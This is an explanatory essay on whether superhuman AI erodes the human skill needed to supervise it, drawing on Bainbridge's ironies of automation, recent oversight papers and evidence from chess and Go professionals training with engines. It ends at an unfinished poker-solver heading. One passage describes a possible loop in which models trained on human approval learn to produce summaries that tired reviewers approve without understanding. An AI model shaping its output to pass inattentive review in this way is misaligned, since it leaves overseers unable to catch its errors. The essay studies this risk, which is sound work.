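# Whether superhuman AI erodes the human expertise needed to supervise it

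## The question and the kinds of skill involved

Human supervision of an AI system means checking what the system produces and being able to correct it, reject it or take over from it. Legislators and companies rely heavily on such supervision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that many fields now treat human oversight as perhaps the last safeguard against AI failures. Oversight works only if the supervisor knows enough to notice mistakes. That becomes doubtful when the system is superhuman, meaning better than the best unaided human at the task, because it still makes errors that people need to catch.

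The worry about such systems runs in four steps:

1. Supervising an AI at a task takes expertise in that task.
2. People gain and keep expertise by practising the task.
3. Once the AI does the task better, it takes over the practice.
4. So the better the AI works, the fewer people remain who can supervise it.

Any of the first three steps can fail. People may be able to check work they could not do themselves. They may deliberately keep practising, or they may learn from the machine.

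### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the first full statement of the argument. It covers process control in industrial plants, with a few examples from the flight deck. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, began with engineers who see the human operator as the unreliable part of the plant. They automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, that leaves the operator with two jobs, checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't.

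Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade with disuse. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new target with a few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again, and a plant that needs manual control has probably gone wrong in some unusual way. People also remember best the knowledge they use often, and Bainbridge held that operators develop a working knowledge of a plant only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. They mostly don't retain what they learn in a classroom without practical exercises.

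This led her to warn that later generations of operators would lack the skills that automated plants relied on. The people monitoring the plants of her day had once run plants by hand, and the plants were "riding on their skills". If she was right, an automated system can look well supervised for as long as its first generation of supervisors stays in the job, and a good safety record from those years is little evidence of how safe the system will be under their successors.

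Her paper makes a second argument, separate from the four steps above. The plant has an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must check that it is doing the job properly. A computer can weigh more variables than a person and apply its rules faster than anyone can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall. If the plant uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate for these decisions, it is unclear on what basis the operator could accept one and reject another. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". Practice would not solve the problem, because even an operator with perfect skills would face it.

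Not all of this carries over to modern AI. Her operators often had minutes or seconds to act, and she thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. Someone reviewing a report or a piece of code usually has more time than those operators did.

### The argument restated for AI agents

Several papers from 2026 apply Bainbridge's work to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a shift from supervising automated processes to evaluating AI-generated work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) worry that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand more work to agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and doubt, which are the habits they need to review an agent's work.

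Mitchell and her co-authors describe a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have, because developers train AI models partly on human approval. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary reads well, training counts the approval as a success, and later models produce more summaries of the kind that tired reviewers approve. The supervisor's decline would then make the next system harder to supervise. Mitchell and her co-authors do not demonstrate that this happens.

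Other writers reach similar conclusions. Gaube and colleagues call it a central dilemma that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), want to avoid a future in which people can delegate a task but cannot accurately judge the outcome. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) goes further, arguing that a society may accept losing the skill of driving but cannot accept losing that of research, because somebody has to judge an AI's surprising result, and the unwritten know-how for that comes from doing experiments.

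Anthropic (2025), in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, interviewed its engineers and described a "paradox of supervision", in which using its model Claude well requires the coding skills that heavy use may erode. One engineer worried less about losing the ability to do the work than about losing the ability to use AI safely for it. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task while a person supervised, corrected and approved it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a person can do all three without understanding the work, and they consider approval without understanding meaningless.

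The agreement among these papers is weaker support than it looks, because most of them set out positions or frameworks without measuring skill loss, and Mitchell, Gaube, Tomašev, Bodkin and their co-authors all cite Bainbridge. Their agreement shows that the argument still persuades people who study oversight, but not that its steps hold in a given field.

### A stronger machine as a teacher

The opposing view starts from the fact that people learn from those who are better than they are. Chess and Go players have improved by training with programs that no human can beat. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks that a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help from a "more knowledgeable other". *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, includes generative AI in this role, alongside teachers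 and peers. By that reasoning, a superhuman AI could be the best teacher available. Some of Anthropic's engineers report similar benefits. One said that testing ideas more quickly had sped up their learning, and a senior engineer thought that juniors who now ask Claude instead of colleagues learn faster.

Another objection is that skills do fade but the loss may not matter. Most programmers no longer understand in depth how a computer handles memory, because newer languages take care of it. One Anthropic engineer said that people who talk about getting rusty assume coding will go back to how it was. Another expected lost skills to return if they were ever needed. But the comparison with programming languages is weaker than it first appears. Programmers could forget about memory because the layer below them became reliable enough to leave alone, and a supervisor's job is to find out whether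 AI work is that reliable yet. Mitchell and colleagues give a related reply to the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the plan is still running.

The two camps disagree more about step 3 than about learning. A chess player who studies with a program still gets practice by playing the next tournament game alone, whereas an engineer who gives a bug to an agent loses the practice of fixing it. Tsim and colleagues make much the same distinction for single tasks. AI help can build skill while the learner keeps doing the judging, but can block it when the AI does the task before the learner has any grasp of it.

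### Words for skill and its loss

"Skill" covers several things in this debate, and they can move in different directions.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Performing skill | The ability to do a task well without help | Baking a good loaf alone |
| Evaluating skill | The ability to tell good work from bad, including work by someone or something else | Hearing that a singer is flat |
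| Unaided performance | How well a person does once the AI is gone | Finding the way across town when the phone battery has died |
| Skill gap | The difference in performance between the AI and the person supervising it | A child's mental arithmetic against a calculator's |
| Deskilling | Losing a skill through lack of practice | Forgetting long division after years with a calculator |
| Never-skilling | Failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it | Never learning to use a clutch, having driven only automatic cars |

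Step 1 of the argument assumes that the skill of evaluating work depends on the skill of doing it, which is often true. One Anthropic engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a gifted junior might suggest, and it took experience to see the danger. But many people who cannot sing can hear a wrong note, so the dependence is weaker in some tasks than in others.

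The usual test of whether a person's skill grew or shrank is how well they perform without the AI, because results achieved with it can't show which happened. *The generative paradox* (2026) uses the term "performance paradox" for cases where the work a person and an AI produce together improves while the person's independent ability stays flat or declines. An employer who looks only at finished work would see improvement even if the person's skill had declined.

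Deskilling is also easier to notice than never-skilling. Tsim and colleagues observe that deskilling shows up as a drop from an earlier, better result. A trainee who never had the skill has no earlier result for comparison, and tests that assume prior competence may miss the gap. A deskilled expert can go back to practising, but someone who never acquired the skill has to be taught it, and the people who could teach it may have retired. *Questions on AI in education* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health, lists a third failure, "mis-skilling", or learning the wrong lessons from flawed tools.

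### Getting better while falling behind

A person's skill can grow while the skill gap widens, as chess ratings illustrate. Under the Elo system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) of the available points. A hypothetical player rated 2000 can therefore expect about 24% of the points against a program rated 2200. After a year of study the player reaches 2100, while a new version of the program reaches 2700. The player would now expect to score about 64% against their former self, but only about 3% against the new program.

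Whether human skill grows and whether people can still supervise AI are separate questions. The rating gap between people and programs is only a rough guide to the second, because a player who loses to a program may still be able to spot its blunders.

Results can improve even as the gap widens. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in every 1,000 contracts it drafts and a lawyer catches 40 of them, so 10 get through. Its successor makes only 5 errors, but they are subtler and the lawyer catches only 1, so 4 get through. Clients are better off, but the lawyer's catch rate has fallen from 80% to 20%. If the new system later develops a serious fault of the same subtle kind, the lawyer will probably miss it.

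*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the oversight a process needs minus the oversight it gets, where oversight means both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. The need falls when an AI makes fewer errors and rises when it works faster, because there is more output to check. Errors that are harder to notice reduce the oversight people achieve. The skill gap and the oversight gap can therefore move in opposite directions.

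### What a supervisor's ability depends on

How well a person can supervise AI depends on practice, feedback, the training of newcomers, attention during review, and the size of the skill gap between the person and the AI.

People build skill partly through work that doesn't contribute to the task at hand. An engineer at Anthropic described how someone tracking down a hard bug by hand reads documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant to it, but learns how the system works along the way. If an AI goes straight to the fault, the person no longer does that reading and loses practice that nobody had thought of as training.

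People learn from feedback whether their judgement was good. A reviewer who approves an AI's work and never hears how it turned out gets little practice at anything except approving. Gaube and colleagues list missing feedback and reduced practice among the causes of eroding expertise.

Training newcomers matters because supervisors retire, so a profession could run out of experts even if every current expert kept their skill. Tomašev and colleagues note that in many fields people build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, which are the tasks most likely to go to AI agents first. *The generative paradox* describes delegations that each make sense on their own but together reduce the number of people who can supervise the AI, recover from its failures and teach successors.

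Supervisors can use their skills only if they pay attention. Bainbridge concluded from studies of vigilance that even a motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for much more than half an hour. She added that having operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Looks Fine to Me* points out that an AI user can likewise keep prompting and approving while barely reading. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, makes the problem worse. The volume of AI output also adds to it, and Bodkin and colleagues expect that volume to overwhelm reviewers long before the work exceeds what experts can understand.

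The size of the skill gap differs from the other four because it also depends on how fast the AI improves, so the supervisor's employer cannot close the gap by looking after its staff better. Bainbridge saw one way to narrow it by changing the machine. Where operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, engineers can make it decide by methods and at a speed that the operators can follow. She conceded that this may not be the most efficient design, so a plant that adopts it may lose some of the benefit it bought the computer for.

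## How chess and Go players improved by training with stronger programs

Chess and Go players have lived with stronger machines for longer than most professions have. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. People still compete against each other, and archives record the moves of their major games. Researchers can now grade games from any decade by the same standard using an engine, a program that plays the game and scores positions and moves. They can therefore check whether unaided play got better or worse after machines became stronger. It mostly got better, but by less than popular accounts suggest, and in top-level chess the gains came gradually.

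### The training loop

A player who trains with an engine usually works in a loop:

1. Play a whole game without help.
2. Run the finished game through the engine, which compares every move with the one it rates best.
3. Find the few moves that cost the most.
4. Try other moves in those positions and see how the engine answers them, until it is clear why the original move failed.
5. Play another game without help.

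The player commits to a move before seeing the engine's score, so the score is feedback on the player's own judgement. Ordinary games give much poorer feedback. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, point out that the result comes only after a long sequence of moves and replies, which makes it hard to tell which decision caused it. A player can win despite a bad 30th move and go on playing that move for years, but can discover the mistake the same evening by checking the game with an engine.

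Books help less, because if an opponent departs slightly from the printed line, the best reply may be completely different. Human coaches and sparring partners can respond to these changes, but good ones are scarce and can only work with one person at a time.

Step 4 takes the most effort because an engine gives a number and a line of best play without explaining either. The player has to find the reason by playing the tempting move and seeing what goes wrong, or they learn only one move for one position.

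### How researchers score a move

To measure whether a whole profession has improved, researchers compare each human move with the engine's best move in the same position. Ratings can't show this because they measure players against one another, so they would stay the same if every professional improved by the same amount.

In Go, researchers usually measure the difference in win probability between the player's move and the engine's choice. If the engine gives its own choice a 62% chance of winning and the player's move 55%, the player's move loses 7 percentage points. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) subtracts that loss from 100, so the move would score 93 on its Decision Quality Index. The win probabilities came from KataGo, a free program stronger than any human, which simulated 10,000 continuations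 for each decision. Go engines can also give the loss in points of territory, which decide the game.

Chess engines traditionally measure advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, call a move an inaccuracy if it is 50 to 100 centipawns worse than the engine's choice, a mistake from 100 to 200, and a blunder from 200 upwards. But the importance of a loss depends on the position. Losing two pawns' worth is disastrous in a balanced game but makes no difference in one that is already won. Their main measure is therefore "accuracy", a percentage for the whole game that reaches 100 if the player made the engine's top choice every time.

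Win probability is also imperfect, because KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its probabilities apply to games in which both sides keep playing like KataGo, so a human can still lose from a position it rates as 99% winning.

All these measures also use the engine as the standard of good play, so some of the measured improvement could come from people learning to play like the engine without playing better. That would be a serious objection if the engine were only slightly stronger than the players, but KataGo is far stronger. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) also found, in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, that players whose moves improved by this measure went on to win more.

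### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Shin and colleagues scored more than 5.8 million decisions by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. Their statistical model compares each player's decisions across years, so a change in who was playing does not by itself produce a trend. Decision quality barely changed for 66 years, which surprised the researchers, then rose steeply after 2016 and 2017, the years of AlphaGo's victory and the first superhuman programs.

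They also looked for the point at which each game left the record, meaning the first move that produced a sequence never seen in any earlier game. As the archive grows, that point should come later and later. After 2016 it came earlier instead. The quality of these novel moves changed as well. Before superhuman AI, a novel move was on average about 0.61 percentage points worse than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, so the penalty for leaving known paths shrank to about 0.09. (A whole profession can leave the old paths and still converge on the same new ones.)

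The paper's title suggests that AI improved play by increasing novelty, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. Improvement could instead have caused the novelty, since players with better judgement can leave familiar lines sooner, trusting themselves to find good moves afterwards.

Choi and colleagues studied a shorter period, 2015 to 2019, around a more precise date. Lee Sedol lost in March 2016, but professionals could not study with a comparable program of their own until Leela became publicly available in February 2017. The researchers scored 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals in 25,033 games. Before the release, the average human move lowered the player's win probability by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. After it, that loss fell by about 0.756 points, or 30.5%, to roughly 1.7.

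Most of that gain came from avoiding bad moves. Choi and colleagues counted an error whenever a player's chance of winning dropped by 10 percentage points or more from that player's previous move. After the release, players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer such errors per game, and their worst mistake of the game reduced their chance of winning by 4 to 7 points less than before. The training loop should have this effect, since step 3 directs players to their biggest errors.

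The gains were largest early in the game, and younger players gained more than older ones. Choi and colleagues had expected the age difference because they thought younger professionals adopt new tools more readily and rely less on habits formed over a career. This matters for the worry about newcomers, because in Go the next generation benefited most from a superhuman program. Young professionals could not have the program play their games for them, so they still did all the playing that people learn from.

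Bilalić and colleagues, summarising a later version of the same research, report that move quality stayed fairly stable until the free program appeared in early 2017, then improved and levelled off again in less than two years. If that timing is right, watching AlphaGo win helped professionals less than having a program they could use to analyse their own games.

### A graph that people misread

A graph in the paper by Shin and colleagues shows decision quality by year as a line with a band around it. The line is almost flat for decades, then rises sharply. Many readers take the band to be the range of players, from the weakest professional to the strongest. Read that way, the graph seems to show that today's weakest professionals play better than the strongest did before AlphaGo.

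The band is a 95% confidence interval for each year's estimated effect. It shows the uncertainty in the estimate for the typical player, which can be small even when players differ a great deal. If the average scores of 100 professionals have a standard deviation of 1 point, most of them will fall within about 2 points of the mean, but the 95% interval for the mean will extend only about 0.2 points either way. The graph therefore supports the claim that a typical professional improved, but it doesn't show how today's weakest players compare with earlier champions.

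### Whether the Go players only memorised

Players could have raised their scores by memorizing the engine's moves. Shin and colleagues tested for this in several ways, some stronger than others.

First they dropped every human move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of all moves since 1950. The quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016. The 40% figure doesn't mean that memorisation accounts for 40% of the improvement. This test rules out only exact copying of KataGo's first choice. It would still count a memorised move as original if the move was KataGo's second choice or another program's first choice.

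Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, which is better evidence because players are less likely to have memorised these moves. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that no earlier game in the archive contains, so nobody could have memorised the best reply to the whole board. Players may still have relied partly on memory, because they learn standard sequences for the corners, and a new board position can include a corner they have studied.

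Another test looked only at moves made just after the opponent had left the engine's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would run out, and those moves improved too. To check whether the rise in novelty came from players copying the AI, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games the AI had played against itself and dated them just before AlphaGo's win. Moves copied from those games would then no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

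Together, these results make it very unlikely that memorisation accounts for all of the improvement. They don't show how much it accounts for, or whether players could explain the moves they had learned to find.

### Chess computers on two sides of the Iron Curtain

Chess computers reached one large group of players later than others, which gives researchers a comparison that the Go studies mostly lack. Companies began selling chess computers in Western Europe in 1977, but the machines spread in the Soviet Union only after the Iron Curtain fell in 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka used this delay to compare more than 50,000 players across 1.6 million tournament games between 1970 and 2000. Western European players improved relative to Soviet players from 1977, and players in the Soviet Union and its successor states began catching up in 1989.

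Much else changed in both places over those years, so Gaessler and Piezunka looked for evidence that the computers in particular had helped. A technical limitation made early chess computers more useful opponents when the human played White. Players with access to them improved more as White than as Black, which general prosperity or better coaching would not easily explain. Players who lived where there were few chess events also gained more, as we would expect if the computers replaced human partners they lacked.

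Only players weaker than the available computers improved by training with them. The first machines played at amateur level at best, so strong players learned little from them, but stronger players began to benefit as the machines improved. In this evidence, people started learning from machines once the machines surpassed them, which is the opposite of the fear that they would stop learning at that point.

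The training also had a drawback. People get tired or lose concentration and throw away a good position in a single move, and part of winning at chess is noticing and punishing such mistakes. Computers don't tire, and players with access to chess computers were worse at exploiting their human opponents' blunders.

This finding bears on supervision more directly than the overall gains do, because supervising an AI consists largely of noticing its mistakes. The players got better at choosing moves, a performing skill, but worse at something closer to an evaluating skill. This is only one result, and exploiting a blunder takes more than spotting it. But it suggests that people learn to catch the kinds of error they meet in training, and that a very reliable trainer gives them little practice at this.

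### Elite chess improved slowly

The evidence is less clear for elite chess players, and two accounts by overlapping teams disagree. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, a conference abstract by Bilalic and Vaci (2024), covers 2.8 million decisions by elite players and reports two periods of substantial improvement. The first came in the late 1990s with personal computers and the internet, and the second in the late 2010s with neural-network engines.

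The full paper by Bilalić and colleagues, which covers more than 11.6 million decisions, does not support this. It follows the world's top 20 players, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65, along with their opponents, from 1985 to 2021. The researchers excluded rapid games, the first ten moves (which players at this level know from theory) and everything after move 60. They then used a statistical method to search for sudden breaks in a trend.

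They found no sudden change in the accuracy of the top 20 players, which improved gradually from the mid-to-late 1990s until the early 2010s. The share of these players' moves that matched the engine's choice rose by only around 2% between 1995 and 2010, while an earlier study by Strittmatter and colleagues of only world champions and their opponents had found a rise of over 8%. The juniors' accuracy jumped around 1999. The over-65s' accuracy jumped in the mid-2010s, before the new engines arrived, and the researchers suspect that sparse data for the earlier years may explain this. They found no sign that neural-network engines had improved the best players by 2021.

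Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated chess player for most of the 2010s, called AlphaZero, DeepMind's neural-network successor to AlphaGo, his "hero" and said that studying it had changed his style. In 2018 and 2019 he was in the middle of a record unbeaten run of 125 games, but the measured quality of his moves, though high, was below its 2012 and 2013 peak. A player's sense of having learned a lot from a machine is therefore not a reliable measure of improvement.

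Bilalić and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference between chess and Go. Publicly available chess engines improved steadily for years and caught up with the best humans between about 2002 and 2006, so top players gained stronger programs to learn from gradually. Neural-network engines later added less than 30 rating points to engines that were already far ahead of humans. In Go, the best program before AlphaGo had a rating of about 2000 on a scale where the best human stood near 4000, and AlphaZero then passed 5000. In about a year, Go professionals went from having no useful program to learn from to having one far stronger than they were.

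### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Human Go players have improved but are still behind the programs. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. He lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves, according to the Korean newspaper report *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026). He won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July and the third by 11.5 points on 21 July, winning the match 2–1.

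The terms of Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo heavily favoured him. A Chinese match report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), put his lead at the start of the third game at 18.5 points. A newspaper account of the second game, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), put the handicap at about 17 points. Shin had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, and the organisers stopped it from computing while he was thinking. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap, although the handicap greatly changes what the result means.

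Judging by the match, the gap between the best human and KataGo is somewhere around two stones under these time limits, but three games are too few for a more precise estimate. A player with an even chance in each game wins at least two out of three half the time, and a player with a 30% chance in each does so about 22% of the time. If KataGo had longer to compute, the human would presumably need a larger handicap to keep the games close.

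The result was still impressive. According to 观察者网, KataGo had dominated its earlier two-stone games against professionals, and observers thought even one win would be a good result for Shin Jinseo. But the match can't show whether the gap has narrowed since 2016, because Lee Sedol played AlphaGo without a handicap and nobody measured how many stones he would have needed. Both human players and programs have improved since then.

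Shin Jinseo won by protecting his lead, avoiding fights and aiming for solid territory. In the second game, he chose a long standard sequence in the opening that used up much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He said afterwards that he had played his own Go instead of imitating the AI, according to 이데일리's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026).

羊城晚报 explained that avoiding fights made sense because when a program like KataGo starts a fight, or leaves one of its own weak groups undefended, a human opponent can be almost certain that it already has an answer. Strong players therefore tend to back away. Backing away is sensible for winning a game with a head start, but a supervisor who did the same would defer to the machine whenever its behaviour looked strange. KataGo does make mistakes, and Shin Jinseo's plan did not depend on recognising them.

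The first game also shows the weakness of win probabilities. 观察者网 put Shin Jinseo's chance of winning at 99% at the start of the third game, but he had lost the first game after starting with the same two stones.

### Did the programs cause the improvement?

Go programs became available to almost everyone at about the same time, and nobody ran an experiment that gave them to some professionals and not others. The main analysis by Shin and colleagues therefore has no comparison group, and anything else that changed around 2017 could in principle explain the rise.

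The nearest thing to a comparison group is players who served in the South Korean army. Bilalić and colleagues describe a 2021 study by some of the same researchers, which found that players who could not use the new programs during their military service did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This supports the claim that the programs caused the improvement, although players in the military probably also had less time to train and fewer strong opponents.

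Growth in the number of players is a weaker alternative explanation. A larger pool of talent would bring in better newcomers, but the analysis compares each player's earlier and later games. Stronger rivals could still push existing players to work harder, but that pressure would normally build up over years, and the data show a sharp improvement after decades of little change.

Online play could raise the measured quality of play by giving people more practice or by making it easier to consult an engine secretly during a game. Neither can explain much of Choi and colleagues' result, because the games they studied end in 2019, before the pandemic moved many tournaments online. In chess, the measured quality of top players and juniors fell in 2020 and 2021. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that playing from home and the growing use of shorter time limits may have contributed.

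The evidence that stronger programs caused the improvement is much weaker for elite chess. The accuracy of the top 20 players correlated with the rating of the best available engine at 0.75, but any two things that both rise over 37 years will correlate. The juniors' jump around 1999 coincided with the spread of the internet, which gave young players databases of games as well as stronger software. Bilalić and colleagues call their evidence for the effect of that period largely circumstantial.

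Access to stronger programs very likely improved professional Go. The quality of play rose suddenly, young players gained more, and the soldiers showed no clear improvement. Access also very likely improved the play of ordinary chess players between 1977 and 2000, and the evidence for this includes a real comparison between regions. The programs probably helped the world's best chess players too, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the internet.

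### Why the rules of the game matter

Engines are now stronger than human players, but tournament rules ban them during play, so prizes, titles and ratings all depend on what a player can do alone. This is why the worry about lost practice mostly doesn't apply to competitive games.

If organisers had instead allowed the same engines at the board, the quality of tournament moves would have risen sharply, since anyone can copy a superhuman move. Players would have had little reason to work through their errors at home, and an engine's analysis of their games would not have measured their own judgement. So the record of chess and Go is evidence only about training with AI under rules that require unaided play.

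Most workplaces have no such rules. An employer or client pays for the finished contract or working software, whether a person or an AI produced it. A lawyer could imitate the chess player by drafting a contract alone, then comparing it with the AI's version and studying the differences, but this takes longer than editing the AI's draft and gives the client nothing extra. Choi and colleagues make a similar distinction between AI as an instructor and AI as an assistant. They give the example of a calculator, which makes its user faster and more accurate but may weaken the user's own arithmetic.

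They nevertheless expect their findings to apply to managers and policymakers, who, like Go players, rely on intuition under uncertainty and time pressure. That resemblance is real, but the differences between Go and these jobs matter more. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn from millions of games against itself until its scores are far more reliable than any person's judgement. A manager who launches a product sees one result, perhaps a year later, and no engine can calculate how much better the other option would have been. A language model can produce criticism of the decision, but the manager has no easy way to tell when that criticism is wrong.

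Gaessler and Piezunka see more promise in simulations. Companies already hire consultants to play competitors in war games, and armies train soldiers against simulated enemies. AI could make such opponents cheaper and more responsive, and the trainee would still make every decision. They add that it is not yet known how well this works outside chess and similar settings. Their finding about blunders also suggests a risk, since a simulated competitor that never makes a tired executive's mistakes would prepare people badly for real competitors.

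Even in chess, the rules against computer help ensure unaided practice only for people who enter tournaments. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to chess computers played in fewer tournaments, apparently because some had entered mainly for practice and could now get it at home. These players were still practicing unaided, since someone playing against a computer has to find every move unless the program offers hints during the game. At work, an employer who wanted to restore lost practice would have to pay for slower work now, and would benefit only if the employee were still there when the AI made a mistake that someone needed to catch.

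## Copying a program's choices without its reasons

An engine doesn't explain its moves, so a player who adopts one may understand why it is good or may only remember it. The player's results won't show which is true as long as the same kind of position keeps coming up. When something changes and the usual move becomes a mistake, a player who knows the reason for the move can see that it no longer holds, while one who has only memorised the move will play it anyway.

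Supervisors of AI systems are needed mainly for such cases, so it matters whether Go and chess players improved by understanding what superhuman programs do or by memorizing it.

### Go openings after 2017

Most Go games begin in the corners, where players follow *joseki*, standard sequences that leave both sides about equally well off. Professionals memorize hundreds of them, which makes the corners a good place to look for copying. For *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the earlier study of move quality, collected 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, and compared the patterns professionals used before and after Leela became available in February 2017.

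Before Leela, the four most common patterns made up between 8% and 13% of those played. Afterwards, the top four made up as much as 37%. The old favourites quickly fell out of use. The most popular new pattern, which had almost never appeared in professional play before, soon accounted for 18.7% of all patterns played.

The researchers also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. To calculate it, they squared each pattern's share and added up the squares. The index for professional Go rose from about 0.005, the value for 200 equally common patterns, to about 0.05, the value for 20. But squaring gives the largest shares the most weight. A pattern with a share of 18.7% adds 0.035 to the index, so a single fashionable opening may account for most of the rise.

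Agreement alone doesn't prove that players copied without thinking, because people who each work out a better answer will also agree. The new patterns do leave the two sides more evenly balanced than the old ones did, according to the program's own estimates.

The strongest tenth of professionals converged more than the weakest tenth. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those the strongest group played, compared with 52.6% for the weakest. Choi and colleagues think this is because the program doesn't give reasons for its moves, so only a strong player can see what a new move is for and how to follow it up. They add that the best players had no stronger players to learn from until the programs arrived. Both explanations are plausible, but the data cover only which patterns players chose, not what they understood. The strongest players may have converged more because they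 spend more hours with the program, or because they need the latest patterns to face opponents who know them.

Professionals also began to spend less of their thinking time on the standard patterns and more on the later part of the game, beyond what they had prepared. Players would do this whether they had memorised their openings or come to understand them thoroughly at home.

### What professionals say they have learned

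Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, said that top players had not yet worked out the general principles behind AI programs' moves. A leading professional named Kim said that learning from AI depended less on reasoning through each move than on developing "a gut feeling". The journalist Michelle Kim reported both remarks in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (MIT Technology Review, February 2026), which users quoted in a forum thread started by Matovic (2026).

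Unlike a memorised answer, a gut feeling can guide a player in a position they have never seen. But players who can't say what prompts the feeling will find it hard to tell when it has stopped being reliable, or to teach it to anyone else.

Lee Sedol was harsher in the same report, saying that he had learned Go as an art and that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art. His complaint is about what the game means to him, and he doesn't seem to think the new generation plays badly. In September 2026, he called the gap in ability between himself and Shin Jinseo "heaven and earth", according to the Korean newspaper 파이낸셜뉴스.

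*第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin Jinseo spends more than ten hours a day with AI and that 37.5% of his moves match its suggestions, compared with an average of 28.5%. The match rate doesn't show whether he copies the program's moves or understands them, since a player with better judgement will also agree with a strong program more often.

After his first game against KataGo in July 2026, Shin Jinseo said that the third move had surprised him completely, that everything he had prepared was gone within two moves, and that he never regained his composure. Yet according to 羊城晚报, he made no mistakes in the opening. His lead shrank gradually until a slight error at move 90 let KataGo take over. Someone who knew only memorised lines would have lost the lead much sooner, so Shin must have been using his own judgement.

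Kim's report also describes benefits. AI has improved training for female professionals, long the underdogs of the game, and has narrowed the gap between players by helping everyone perfect their opening moves. One female professional analysed male players' games with AI and saw that they make mistakes too. She learned to see their play more critically, although the program identified the mistakes for her.

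### Whether the improvement goes beyond the opening

Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, a competitive Go player and teacher, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that professionals have mostly memorised the programs' favourite patterns. The study by Shin and colleagues covers only the first 60 moves, while a game played to the end usually lasts about 240. According to Vazquez Nuñez, an earlier study by a related group found that play had improved only up to move 60. A tournament player makes perhaps five to ten real decisions before then, and these matter less than later ones.

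Vazquez Nuñez also rejects the tests for memorisation that Shin and colleagues ran, because a new board position can be made up of familiar corners. In one of Vazquez Nuñez's own practice games, the position by move 7 did not appear in a database of 80,000 games, but through move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised as part of local patterns. Players may also still be relying on memory after an opponent departs from the program's first choice, because early in the game there are often more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and strong players tend to know the replies.

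This objection weakens the case that the players did more than memorise. Remembered corner patterns could explain more of the improvement than the tests suggest, especially since Choi and colleagues have shown how widely the new patterns spread. But players still have to choose which pattern suits the rest of the board, so playing the opening isn't pure recall.

The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that professionals learned nothing useful for the rest of the game. Vazquez Nuñez points out that an early mistake worth one point of territory can lower a player's win probability by 10 to 20 percentage points in a close game, but barely changes it once one side is far ahead. A study based on win probability could therefore miss improvements late in the game, when many games are already decided. Professionals may also have had more to learn from the programs about openings, where people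 could never calculate the consequences, than about close fighting, where they were already strong.

### What a poker solver computes

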